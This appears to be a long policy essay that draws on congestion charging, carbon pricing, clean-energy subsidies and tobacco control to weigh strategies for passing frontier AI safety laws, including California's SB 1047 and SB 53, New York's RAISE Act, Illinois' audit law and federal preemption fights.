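Advocates sometimes hope that voters will accept a strict law once they have lived with it. The best-known example is Stockholm, which charged drivers to enter and leave its centre during a trial from January to July 2006. About a third of residents had supported the charge beforehand. Traffic fell by around a fifth, and in a referendum that September just over half of voters chose to keep the charge. By 2011 support had reached about 70%.

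Drivers could see the benefit almost immediately, and the trial had a fixed end, so voters knew they could get rid of the charge. But many surrounding municipalities held their own votes and rejected it. Their residents had to pay to drive into the city but got less of the benefit.

By contrast, Canada's consumer carbon charge did not last. The federal charge on fuels began in 2019 at C$20 a tonne and reached C$80 in 2024. The government returned most of the money to households through regular payments, and most families received more than they paid directly. The Conservatives still made "axe the tax" their main slogan, and in March 2025 the new Liberal prime minister, Mark Carney, cut the charge to zero as one of his first acts in office.

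Skocpol had favoured paying the proceeds of a carbon price to citizens so that they would defend the policy. Canada's experience suggests that this isn't enough if people notice the price at the petrol station but not the payment in their bank account. The charge also rose every year, which gave opponents a regular occasion to attack it. Carney kept the separate carbon price on large industrial polluters, a charge that voters rarely see. Rules for AI developers are more like the industrial price, so they may be less likely to provoke a public revolt but also less likely to gain devoted supporters.

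### Popular subsidies can disappear too

The clean energy subsidies in the US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 were supposed to avoid these problems. The law offered companies $161 billion in incentives to build wind turbines, solar panels and the factories that make them. Much of the investment went to Republican and swing states, where the law's designers hoped it would create support in both parties.

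In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to cancel or phase out most of the law's climate measures, according to Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA*. President Trump signed the final version that July. CSIS's *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate?* argues that the Senate version amounted to a full repeal for wind and solar power. In *After the Green Vortex*, Nordhaus called the House vote "the nail in the coffin" for the theory that such subsidies create their own political defenders.

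In *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns*, Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley (2026) surveyed more than 5,000 people in 2024 and found that those who lived near a new project were more likely to notice it but no more likely to credit President Biden. DeSmith reported in *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks* that 49% of all respondents held their governor at least partly responsible for the projects and 41% gave Biden some credit.

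The researchers also collected public statements about more than 300 projects. Governors and company executives spoke about the projects often and tended to credit state and local officials. Biden spoke about the law less and less after it passed. The projects were popular, and 81% of Democrats and half of Republicans said they helped the local economy. But few people had a reason to connect them with a vote in Congress.

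The Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up* adds that workers at the new plants did little to mobilise. A factory can employ hundreds of people who like their jobs but never call their representative about a tax credit. By contrast, investors and manufacturers in the German renewable industry were organised and knew which law they depended on.

Driscoll still thinks the subsidies could have prepared the way for a carbon price if they had lasted. They had less than three years, whereas other countries took 5 to 18. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help campaigners who have to pass a second law quickly. The act had also passed without any Republican votes, so the next Republican majority had little reason to protect it.

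### Who would gain from stricter AI rules

The early measures in Germany and California helped because they created businesses that would profit from stricter rules, and because they made those rules cheaper or easier to carry out. A transparency law may not create any such business. Developers can write safety plans with the staff they already have, and nobody earns more money if Congress later requires a licence. Other first steps might do better:

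| First step | Who could gain from stricter rules later | What else it could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency law | Probably no industry | Incident reports, legal definitions and trained officials |
| Mandatory outside testing | Testing and audit firms | Better and cheaper tests |
| Liability with compulsory insurance | Insurers, if safer models mean fewer claims | Estimates of what accidents cost |
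| Public money for safety research | Firms that sell safety and monitoring tools | Cheaper ways to meet a strict standard |
| Licensing | Developers that already have a licence | A regulator with the power to refuse |

Among the measures with solid public support, mandatory testing looks most similar to Germany's renewable energy law. Each new testing duty would bring audit firms more work, so they would have a reason to lobby for it and the expertise to answer companies' objections. But unlike solar manufacturers, which can keep growing until a country burns no coal at all, auditors would have nothing to audit if governments halted frontier development. A testing industry could therefore help pass licensing and then oppose a pause.

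Licensing also risks locking in bad rules. A licensed company may support rules that keep out new competitors while opposing any that would make its own licence harder to renew.

A transparency law could still lower the institutional barrier, as California's smog rules did. It would give officials practice in dealing with developers, and a testing bill could start from its definition of a frontier model. Its incident reports might help even more by letting voters read about accidents, since they can't see the ones that safety plans prevent. The Hugging Face incident made catastrophic risk more believable to people in Engagious' focus groups. Incident reports can only have that effect if the law makes the serious ones public.

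Time is the biggest difference between environmental policy and AI policy. Germany's renewable firms grew while its utilities lost ground, so waiting helped the supporters of stricter rules. In AI, the companies that would have to obey the rules are growing too, and a new testing industry would start out much smaller than they are. If dangerous systems are only a few years away, even a five-year progression from weak rules to strong ones could finish too late.

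Advocates who can't wait could put popular and unpopular measures in the same bill. *Effects of policy design complexity on public support for climate policy* tested such packages on 9,115 people in the United States and Germany and found that combining measures people wanted with ones they didn't could increase support for strict climate policies. An AI bill could pair licensing with whistleblower protection and mandatory testing. But people can pay special attention to the most obviously costly part of a package, and opponents would point it out.

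## Which tobacco measures were popular and which cut smoking

Tobacco is a better test than climate policy of whether popular measures work, because researchers can count smokers before and after a law takes effect. Most people in rich countries don't smoke, so tobacco rules mainly restrict a minority and tend to be popular. *Public acceptability of government intervention to change health-related behaviours*, a review of opinion research, found more support for measures that are less intrusive, protect children or are already in force. *Exploring public support for novel tobacco and alcohol control policies*, by Buss, Shahab and colleagues, found a similar pattern in Britain between 2021 and 2023. Limits on product availability tended to get the least support, but all but one of the policies surveyed had majority support.

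The measures differ much more in how companies reacted and in how well they worked. Most of the effects below come from two reviews. *A systematic review and network meta-analysis of population-level interventions to tackle smoking* (Akter, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) covered 476 studies of many kinds of policy. *Effectiveness of tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship bans on smoking prevalence* (Saad, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) covered 16 studies of advertising bans.

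| Measure | Popularity | Companies' reaction | Effect on smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning labels | High | Accepted a mild US label in 1965 | 86% higher odds of quitting (Akter and colleagues) |
| Youth sales bans | High | Ran their own youth programmes | No clear effect on the share who smoke (Akter and colleagues) |
| Taxes | Mixed | Fought them | 11% lower odds of smoking (Akter and colleagues) |
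| Smoke-free laws | Divided at first, high later | Fought them and sought weaker state laws | 19% lower odds of smoking (Akter and colleagues) |
| Advertising bans | Generally high | Accepted a US broadcast ban, fought wider bans | 20% lower odds of smoking, 37% lower risk of starting (Saad and colleagues) |

In a country where 20% of people smoke, 19% lower odds of smoking would bring the share down to about 17%. The estimate for youth sales bans is so uncertain that the share could be anywhere from 16% to 28%.

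The tax figure is hard to compare with the others because its effect depends on the size of the tax. A government can also raise a tax repeatedly, whereas a ban on smoking in bars is a one-time change. Akter and colleagues cite an estimate that a 10% price rise cuts tobacco consumption by about 4% in rich countries and 5% in poorer ones. If each successive 10% rise has the same effect, a 50% rise would cut consumption in a rich country by about 15%.

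*The effects of tobacco control policies on global smoking prevalence* (Flor, Reitsma and colleagues, 2021) estimates what 155 countries could have achieved by acting in 2009. High cigarette prices alone would have reduced the number of smokers in 2017 by about 53 million. The strictest warnings, advertising bans and smoke-free laws together would have reduced it by about 49 million, and all of these measures combined by about 100 million. Yet tax is the measure governments have been slowest to adopt. According to *Price Policy and Taxation as Effective Strategies for Tobacco Control*, only 13% of the world's population lived in countries with adequate tobacco taxes in 2020.

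California's experience shows why politicians hesitate to back tobacco taxes. In a March 2012 poll, 67% of likely voters supported adding a dollar of tax to each pack of cigarettes. Tobacco companies spent about $47 million against the ballot measure, and it lost in June by less than one percentage point. Voters approved a two-dollar increase in 2016.

The reviews don't support an exact ranking of the measures. In Akter and colleagues' comparison, smoke-free laws did better than taxes, but the laws' effect on the number of smokers appeared only in studies that measured it within 15 months. Flor and colleagues found that tightening smoke-free laws by one step on a World Health Organization scale had a smaller effect than tightening warnings or advertising bans. Most of the research is observational, and governments often introduce several measures at once. The safer conclusion is that most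 of these measures reduce smoking and that ordinary youth sales bans have the weakest record.

### The price of the first warning label

In January 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking caused lung cancer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, then proposed that cigarette packs and advertisements warn of death from cancer and other diseases. The tobacco companies won a delay and then persuaded Congress to override the rule, according to the National Commission on Marihuana and Drug Abuse's *History of Tobacco Regulation*.

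Congress passed a milder cigarette warning law in 1965. Packs had to warn that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", but advertisements needed no warning. The act also barred the FTC, states and cities from requiring anything stronger until 1969. The companies had reportedly decided that some law was inevitable and accepted a weak label to protect their advertising. Health groups denounced the bill as inadequate, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965*.

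The label seems to have done very little. The FTC later told Congress there was "virtually no evidence" of a significant effect. Sales held steady, and in 1967 the companies spent about $200 million on radio and television advertising. Modern warnings work better, especially large pictures, although Akter and colleagues found signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. A popular type of measure can therefore have weak and strong versions.

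The act did help campaigners in one way, by requiring the FTC to report every year on whether the label worked and to recommend new laws. The historian Allan Brandt told the journalist Friedman that the rules were "very weak" but showed that Congress could regulate a powerful industry to protect health. In 1970 Congress passed a second act, which strengthened the warning and banned cigarette advertising on television and radio, so starting with a weak law seems to have helped lead to a stronger one.

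But the second act also stopped states from restricting cigarette advertising for health reasons, according to the CDC's *Legislation*, a list of federal tobacco laws. Acts in 1984 and 1986 required more specific warnings and again blocked other warnings. The original restriction was due to last four years, but it was expanded, and states regained some power over advertising only in 2009, after four decades.

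The companies also used these laws in court. They argued, in a case reproduced in LSU Law's *Supreme Court Rules Cigarette Labeling Act Preempts Some State Tort Law Claims*, that the two acts protected them from liability for anything they had done after 1965. In 1992 the Supreme Court partly agreed. Smokers could no longer sue over missing warnings in advertisements published after the second act took effect, but they could still sue over false statements.

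Even the broadcast ban was partly a bargain with the cigarette companies. From 1967, television and radio stations that ran cigarette advertisements also had to carry anti-smoking messages, and cigarette consumption began to fall. The companies offered to stop advertising on air. Once they had stopped, stations no longer had to carry the anti-smoking messages. Most of the messages disappeared, and consumption rose again for a few years.

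The earlier example with two bills shows how much value such a clause can destroy. Suppose bill A is a federal transparency law that stops states from doing more, and bill B is a state licensing law. Passing A then reduces B's chance of passing to zero, so starting with A is worth 1.5 units, compared with 1.95 for starting with B.

### The argument over selling to teenagers

Laws against selling cigarettes to minors were among the most popular tobacco measures, and by August 2001 all 50 US states and more than 1,100 local governments had them. In 2002 Pamela Ling, Anne Landman and Stanton Glantz argued that campaigners should abandon these laws.

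Their first objection was that the laws didn't reduce teenage smoking. Shops sold fewer cigarettes to teenagers, but teenagers got them in other ways. Between 1995 and 1999, fewer high school smokers bought their own cigarettes in shops, and more gave somebody else money to buy them. Most teenage smokers smoked only occasionally, so a few cigarettes from friends could keep them supplied.

They also objected that the programmes helped the industry. Telling teenagers that smoking was for adults could make it more attractive. The companies' own youth campaigns made them look responsible, and most people couldn't tell these campaigns from the ones health groups ran. Training shopkeepers to check identification also gave the companies local allies, who could warn them when a council was considering a smoke-free law. In Ohio in 1995, a proposed bill that was supposedly about youth access would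 also have limited local health boards' power to restrict smoking, but it failed.

Philip Morris's internal documents support this account. Youth Today's *Tobacco Industry Youth Smoking Prevention Programs* (2002) reports that the company judged its youth programmes partly by whether they reduced the number of laws restricting its sales. In 1998, when federal legislation threatened higher taxes and advertising limits, the company created a youth smoking prevention department with a budget of $100 million a year. A former marketing and sales executive ran the department, according to *It doesn't seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes*, a study of the company's work on smoking cessation.

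Other researchers thought the problem was poor enforcement. *Enforcement of underage sales laws as a predictor of daily smoking* cites controlled studies in which youth smoking fell by 28% to 70% in communities that enforced the law strictly. *Overview of systematic reviews on the health-related effects of government tobacco control* (Hoffman and Tan, 2015) noted that reviews also disagreed. Fichtenberg and Glantz's review found no benefit, while DiFranza concluded that the laws worked if they stopped shops from selling to minors. *Strengthening Communities' Youth Access Policies May Facilitate Clean Indoor Air Action* (Jason, Hunt and colleagues, 2007) suggested that work on youth access could lead to smoke-free rules rather than crowd them out.

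Raising the purchase age to 21 was partly meant to stop teenagers from getting tobacco through older friends, since a 17-year-old is less likely to know someone who is 21 than someone who is 18. Needham, Massachusetts, raised its age in 2005, and more than 100 places had followed by 2015, according to *Beyond Tobacco Prevention*. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Tobacco 21 Laws to Reduce Underage Access* reports that over 500 local governments and 19 states had already raised the age when Congress did so nationwide in 2019. The Institute of Medicine had predicted in 2015 that a national law would eventually mean a quarter fewer people taking up smoking between the ages of 15 and 17, and 15% fewer between 18 and 20.

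Davies, Bogdanovica and colleagues (2024) reviewed 34 estimates in *What is the Relationship Between Raising the Minimum Legal Sales Age*. Sixteen clearly favoured the higher age, fourteen found no clear effect, one favoured the lower age and three didn't include a significance test. The reviewers had moderate confidence that the laws reduced smoking among people aged 18 to 20 and low confidence that they did so among younger teenagers. *US Tobacco 21 Policies and Potential Mortality Reductions by State* uses a much more optimistic estimate, a 34% fall among people aged 18 to 20.

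Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the evidence base*, combined four studies of people aged 11 to 20 and found that smoking was one percentage point lower under the new laws, a difference that could have been due to chance. They also describe a study in which stronger versions of the law, which required retailers to have a licence, set out penalties and let local governments go further, reduced smoking. Ling, Landman and Glantz were therefore probably right about the laws they examined, but "youth access" laws include both weak and fairly effective ones.

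### How smoke-free laws won support

Smoke-free laws were harder to pass at first but became popular later. California voters rejected statewide smoking restrictions in 1978 and 1980 after expensive industry campaigns. Campaigners then turned to city councils, where companies had to oppose local residents in many small disputes. In a 1994 speech, a Philip Morris vice-president said the company had needed a way to "control the bleeding" from local laws.

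That same year Philip Morris backed a California ballot measure that would have set statewide smoking restrictions and cancelled stronger local ones. About 71% of voters rejected it. A state law that restricted smoking in most workplaces took effect in 1995 and covered bars from 1998. The local laws had let Californians see that restaurants could stay in business without allowing smoking.

The best before-and-after figures come from Ireland, which banned smoking in workplaces, including pubs, in March 2004. Geoffrey Fong and colleagues interviewed smokers before the law and again about nine months after it took effect. Support among these smokers for a complete ban rose from 13% to 46% for pubs and from 45% to 77% for restaurants. The share who had seen people smoking on their last visit to a pub fell from 98% to 5%.

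These were smokers, who had the most to lose, and most still didn't want a complete ban in pubs. But the rise in support suggests that a poll taken before a law passes can underestimate how popular it will become, as happened with Stockholm's congestion charge. People could smell the difference on their clothes the next morning. Voters would have no such obvious sign that a licensing law for frontier models was working, because they wouldn't notice any change in their daily lives when regulators stopped a system from being built.

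### The deal that campaigners refused

By 1997 about 40 states were suing the cigarette companies for the cost of treating sick smokers. Michael Pertschuk, a former chairman of the FTC, describes what followed in *Smoke in Their Eyes* (2001). State attorneys general, private lawyers and Matthew Myers of the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids negotiated with the companies and announced a deal in June.

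The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, give up billboards and cartoon characters, and print stronger warnings. They would accept limited regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and pay penalties if youth smoking didn't fall by agreed amounts. In return, Congress would bar class actions and punitive damages for past conduct, and would cap what the companies paid each year in other lawsuits. The negotiators had won far more concessions than any earlier tobacco law contained, but the deal needed Congress's approval.

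C. Everett Koop, a former surgeon general, and David Kessler, who had recently stepped down as head of the FDA, thought the companies were getting too much. Lawsuits had exposed the companies' internal documents and forced them to negotiate, so legal protection would take away the campaigners' best source of pressure. Koop and Kessler also objected to the limits on the FDA's power to regulate nicotine. Glantz and many grassroots campaigners opposed any deal that protected the companies in court. Some were also angry that Myers had joined secret talks on behalf of a movement that hadn't agreed to them.

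Their refusal seemed to work at first. Senator John McCain's bill would have raised the price of a pack by $1.10 over five years, put fewer limits on the FDA and offered the companies less protection. A Senate committee approved it 19 to 1 in April 1998. The companies then withdrew their support and spent about $40 million on advertisements attacking the bill as a tax increase. Senators removed what remained of the cap on damages, which gave the companies even less reason to support the bill again. In June supporters got 57 votes to end debate, three short of the 60 they needed, and the bill failed.

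That November the companies settled with 46 states for about $206 billion over 25 years. The settlement restricted billboards and advertising aimed at young people, and companies raised their prices to pay for it. But it didn't include FDA regulation of tobacco, penalties for missing youth smoking targets, or national rules on smoke-free workplaces, and it didn't require states to spend the money on reducing smoking. Congress didn't give the FDA authority over tobacco until 2009.

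Pertschuk blames both camps. Myers negotiated without enough support from the people who would have to defend the deal, and his opponents failed to see when their pressure had won about as much as Congress would accept. Advocates of quiet compromise can learn from Myers that an agreement with companies may fall apart if other campaigners first read about it in a newspaper. Those who make strong demands can learn from his opponents to decide beforehand what improved offer they would accept.

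Even a united movement might not have saved the bill, given the industry's advertising and strong Republican opposition. The refusal also did less harm than it might have. The share of American high school seniors who had smoked in the past month fell from 36.5% in 1997 to about 20% in 2009 without the federal law. The lawsuits and higher prices gave tobacco campaigners other ways to make progress. AI campaigners who turn down a federal deal may not have such a good fallback.

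### A ban for people too young to vote

Britain has now passed a measure much stronger than a purchase age of 21. From 1 January 2027, shops may not sell tobacco at any age to people born on or after 1 January 2009 (NHS, *What is the new law on tobacco*, 2024, since updated). The bill became law in April 2026 (Partridge, *Tobacco & Vapes Bill receives Royal Assent*, 2026). In August, the Department of Health and Social Care published guidance for retailers, *Selling tobacco, herbal smoking products and cigarette papers* (2026).

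The ban polls well on its own. YouGov (2023) found that 40% of adults in England strongly supported it and 27% tended to support it. *Public support for a smokefree society*, by the British anti-smoking charity ASH, put support at 68% and opposition at 13%. Even smokers supported it, by 52% to 24%.

Support was much lower when people could choose another option. Only 39% chose the generational ban in a Yonder Consulting survey, according to *Public opinion on generational tobacco ban in the UK* in Asian Trader, a magazine for shopkeepers. ASH replied to polls of this kind in *Dodgy data*, pointing out that 68% had chosen one of two ways of raising the age and only 25% wanted to keep it at 18. Support for the AI Policy Institute's ban on more powerful AI also fell when voters could choose standards instead. Parliament still passed the generational ban, so a measure can become law even if it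 looks unpopular in a forced choice.

It helped that the ban takes nothing away from adults who already smoke. The oldest people it covers were 14 when the government proposed it in 2023, so almost no voters stood to lose the right to buy cigarettes. Both main parties also sponsored it. A Conservative government introduced the first version, and a Labour government passed the final one. An AI law could similarly exempt existing models and restrict only more powerful ones. That would spare current users, but it wouldn't satisfy companies that have already spent billions building the next generation.

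New Zealand passed a ban with the same birth date but repealed it before it took effect. The December 2022 law also included rules to remove most of the nicotine from cigarettes and cut the number of tobacco shops by about 90%. National and ACT, then in opposition, voted against it. They took office with New Zealand First after the 2023 election, and the new government repealed the measures in February 2024. The incoming finance minister had said the extra tobacco revenue would help pay for tax cuts. Parliament has not revived the ban.

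The repeal came before the law could gain support by working. Delaying the start of a strict law may make it easier to pass, but it also gives opponents time to win an election before the law takes effect. Britain's ban has got further, but nobody can yet measure its effect on smoking.

### How far tobacco resembles AI

Scientists could measure the harm from smoking, which gave tobacco campaigners an advantage that AI campaigners lack. Smoking killed about 7.1 million people in 2017, according to Flor and colleagues. If yearly surveys showed that a measure wasn't working, campaigners could try something else. AI's worst harms are still forecasts, so if a country passes an ineffective AI law and no catastrophe follows, its supporters can credit the law, and nobody can easily prove them wrong.

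Campaigners also had decades to correct their mistakes. FDA regulation came 44 years after the first federal warning label. Many people died because of the delay, but at every stage there were still people to protect and a legislature that could act. Someone who expects an AI system to escape human control within a few years has little reason to expect the same chance to correct mistakes.

Local laws are also less useful for AI than for tobacco. A town that bans smoking in restaurants protects the people who eat there, but if it restricts AI training, a company can train its models elsewhere. State laws may do more, since a large state can set conditions for companies that want to do business there.

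The tobacco and AI industries also differ. Cigarettes kill people who use them as intended, and tobacco companies spent years denying it. AI has large benefits, and several heads of AI companies have warned about its dangers. Their support for a safety law could be sincere, self-interested or both.

### What industry support can reveal

The tobacco record suggests comparing a bill that companies support with what they would face if it failed. In 1965 the alternative was the FTC's harsher warning, and a few years later it was a stream of anti-smoking messages on television. AI campaigners could make the same comparison for a transparency law that companies endorse. If the likely alternative is no law, the endorsement may simply make the law easier to pass, but if it is mandatory testing, the companies may be supporting the law to avoid the testing.

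A law that the tobacco industry supports may still reduce smoking. Altria, which owns Philip Morris USA, backed a national purchase age of 21 in 2019, when the industry faced growing pressure over flavoured vapes, and raising the age probably reduced smoking among young adults. Altria also supported the 2009 law that gave the FDA authority over tobacco, while some of its smaller rivals opposed it. A large company may like a rule because it can afford to comply and its competitors can't.

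Praise for a law after it has passed is also much weaker evidence about the law than support while legislators are still writing it. Peter Nixon, who runs Philip Morris International's business in Britain and Ireland, called the new British act "a step forward" after it had passed, in *The crucial next stage of the Tobacco and Vapes Act* (Nixon, 2026). By then the company could no longer stop the act, but it still had an interest in how ministers used their new powers.

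Campaigners who assume that every industry endorsement is a trap can also make themselves look extreme. The Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, planned to bring this about by provoking health groups into attacking its youth programmes. An AI company could do the same by endorsing a decent bill and waiting for safety groups to denounce it. Company opposition is also an unreliable sign that a rule would work, since companies fight expensive rules that do little good too.

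A preemption clause is better evidence than an endorsement because anyone can read it. It matters whether the clause blocks stronger rules or only weaker ones, whether it limits lawsuits, and when it ends. An expiry date offers limited protection, since Congress replaced the 1965 restriction with a broader one. Preemption can still be worth accepting if the federal rule is strong enough, including in the current fights over state AI laws. A federal licensing system that replaced a few state disclosure laws would probably reduce harm overall. But a federal disclosure law that stopped states from requiring tests could repeat the 1965 bargain.

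## What AI laws and campaigns have shown since 2024

Three US states have passed laws on frontier AI safety since 2025, while Congress has passed none. The laws are too new for anyone to know whether they reduce harm. But politicians have passed, weakened or blocked enough AI measures to test the three views on strategy with cases from AI policy.

### California's vetoed bill and its replacement

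State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. They would also have needed a way to turn off any model they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). If a violation led to deaths or serious damage, the state could have sued for up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training.

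OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, as did CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, which argued that it would stifle innovation. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* names Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Center for AI Safety among the bill's supporters. The legislature passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

Most polls had found majority support for the bill, and one co-sponsor responded to the veto with a press release titled *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024). The bill was both strong and popular, and it had passed the legislature, but one official blocked it and had little reason to think voters would punish him for it.

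In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it could give the public "a false sense of security". This is a worry about crowding out, applied to a strong bill instead of a weak one. But a year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only very large models and puts its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so SB 1047's focus on large models probably didn't decide the veto.

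SB 53 requires much less of companies. Large developers must publish a safety plan and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects whistleblowers. It has no shutdown or outside audit requirement. An earlier draft would have required audits from 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement before the final vote. City & State New York (2025) reported that AI developers had obtained significant changes to the bill.

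### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines would have been up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

Governor Kathy Hochul complained that New York's RAISE Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She opened negotiations by proposing a near copy of California's SB 53. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes a reported threat to substitute the California text or veto the bill. The sponsors accepted most of the California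 text but kept some of their own provisions. Hochul signed the bill in December on condition that the legislature amend it. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) dates the final version to March 27, 2026.

Illinois then went further than either state with SB 315, which will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The state senate passed the bill 52 to 5 (*Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements*), and the house passed it unanimously (Varona, 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit requirement a significant step beyond the other two laws.

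| Bill or law | Main threshold | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Over $100 million to train a model | Safety plan, reasonable care, shutdown ability, yearly outside audit | 10% of training compute cost, 30% for repeat violations | Vetoed September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Published safety plan, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
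| RAISE Act, New York, as first passed | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Safety plan, yearly review, incident reports within 72 hours, no release of unreasonably risky models | $10 million, then $30 million | Rewritten before taking effect |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Published safety plan, incident reports within 72 hours, new state oversight office | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 2027 |
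| SB 315, Illinois | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Published safety plan, incident reports, whistleblower protection, yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 2027; safety plans and audits from January 2028 |

For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue. Under SB 1047, the fine for a first violation that caused serious harm could have been at least $10 million, because the bill covered only models that cost at least $100 million to train.

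Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the Illinois audit as a compliance audit. The developer still writes its own safety plan, so a company with an undemanding plan could pass the audit and release a dangerous model. The audit may be most useful for catching companies that ignore their own promises.

### Sequencing, retreat or contrast

Advocates could call this history a success for sequencing, because Illinois added audits to an approach that California had tested first. A critic could call it a retreat, because campaigners lost a strong bill and settled for what companies would accept. Another possibility is that SB 1047 helped SB 53 by making it look moderate, which would be a radical flank effect.

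SB 1047 helped bring about SB 53, though not necessarily because SB 53 looked milder by comparison. On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom announced that AI experts would help the state write better rules, and he promised in his veto message that California would "not abandon its responsibility". The experts' report of June 2025 favoured transparency, and Wiener revised SB 53 to follow much of their advice. Newsom would have had less reason to convene the panel if he hadn't just vetoed a bill with wide support. The bill's backers claimed in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) that it had brought AI safety to the forefront of a national movement.

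There is less evidence that SB 1047 changed what companies thought was reasonable. Several had promised the White House in July 2023 to report publicly on their models' abilities and limits, so they were open to some disclosure before Wiener wrote the bill. The evidence for a contrast effect would be stronger if it showed that legislators or lobbyists opposed a disclosure law before SB 1047 and accepted one afterwards because they feared something worse.

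California's legislators approved yearly audits in 2024, before any state had a transparency law. This counts against the case for sequencing, since they didn't need to pass a weaker law first and lacked only the governor's signature. SB 53 may still have made it easier to win the governor's approval in Illinois, where Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers based their bill on the California and New York laws. A company already following two similar laws has less new work to do under a third.

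SB 53 had the opposite effect in New York. It gave Hochul a ready-made alternative to a stronger bill that had already passed, and that bill's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models was dropped. In terms of the earlier worked example, passing the weak bill A seems to have lowered the chances of a strong bill in New York and raised the chances of a slightly stronger one in Illinois. Neither state was voting on licensing, so the record doesn't show how a transparency law affects the chances of licensing.

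The next steps California and New York take should help distinguish these explanations. If they add audits, and the auditors' findings lead to rules on which models companies may release, sequencing will look much more plausible. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws already amount to a national standard in practice. If companies use that standard to argue against any further duties, the weak laws will have started to crowd out stronger ones. Even though audits returned, the critic who calls this a retreat will have a good case if liability and shutdown requirements never do.

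### Blocking and building in Congress

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version linked the moratorium to broadband funding. Senator Marsha Blackburn negotiated a five-year version with exemptions for child safety and artists' rights, then withdrew her support because she thought the exemptions were too weak. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

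The opposition was less united than that vote suggests. A day earlier, the compromise had looked as if it might pass. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it only after the compromise collapsed. Still, state officials from both parties, child-safety groups, musicians and AI safety groups had opposed the moratorium, and together they made it hard to defend.

The moratorium's opponents could block it without agreeing on which state laws were worth keeping. This supports Leicht's argument that a broad coalition can block a law more easily than it can write one, but any group finds it easier to block a law in Congress than to pass one. The moratorium was itself a new law, and its supporters failed to pass it even with the White House and much of the industry behind them.

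Republican leaders again considered preempting state AI laws in late 2025, this time through the annual defence bill, but left the provision out. President Trump then signed an executive order that aimed to limit state laws through federal lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* points out that an order can't cancel a state law by itself, and that Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later. Illinois passed its law the following summer.

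Federal proposals to override state AI laws have become more favourable to safety advocates. The 2025 moratorium would have overridden state laws without putting any federal rules in their place, whereas the 2026 Senate draft would override them but let the federal government block unsafe models. State laws may have strengthened the advocates' position by giving companies a reason to want a single federal rule. If so, even a transparency law that does little to reduce harm directly could be worth passing, because advocates could trade it for a federal rule. The danger is that they accept a weak rule that also prevents better ones, as the cigarette labelling law of 1965 did.

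### What a data center moratorium would do

The data center bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez tries to turn local anger into national AI policy. Sanders, in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, proposes to stop not only new construction but also upgrades to existing AI data centers. Work could resume only after Congress had passed laws that met a long list of conditions. Those laws would have to:

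- require federal approval of AI products before release
- prevent AI from displacing workers and share the industry's wealth with the public
- keep new data centers from raising electricity bills or harming the environment
- let affected communities reject a data center
- deny data centers government subsidies and make them provide union jobs

The first condition is a form of licensing, though it covers release, not training. The others would attract allies, but they would also give those allies reasons to keep the moratorium after the safety problem was solved, or to trade away the safety condition for something they wanted more. One Congress can't bind the next, so a later majority could lift the moratorium with an ordinary law that met none of the conditions.

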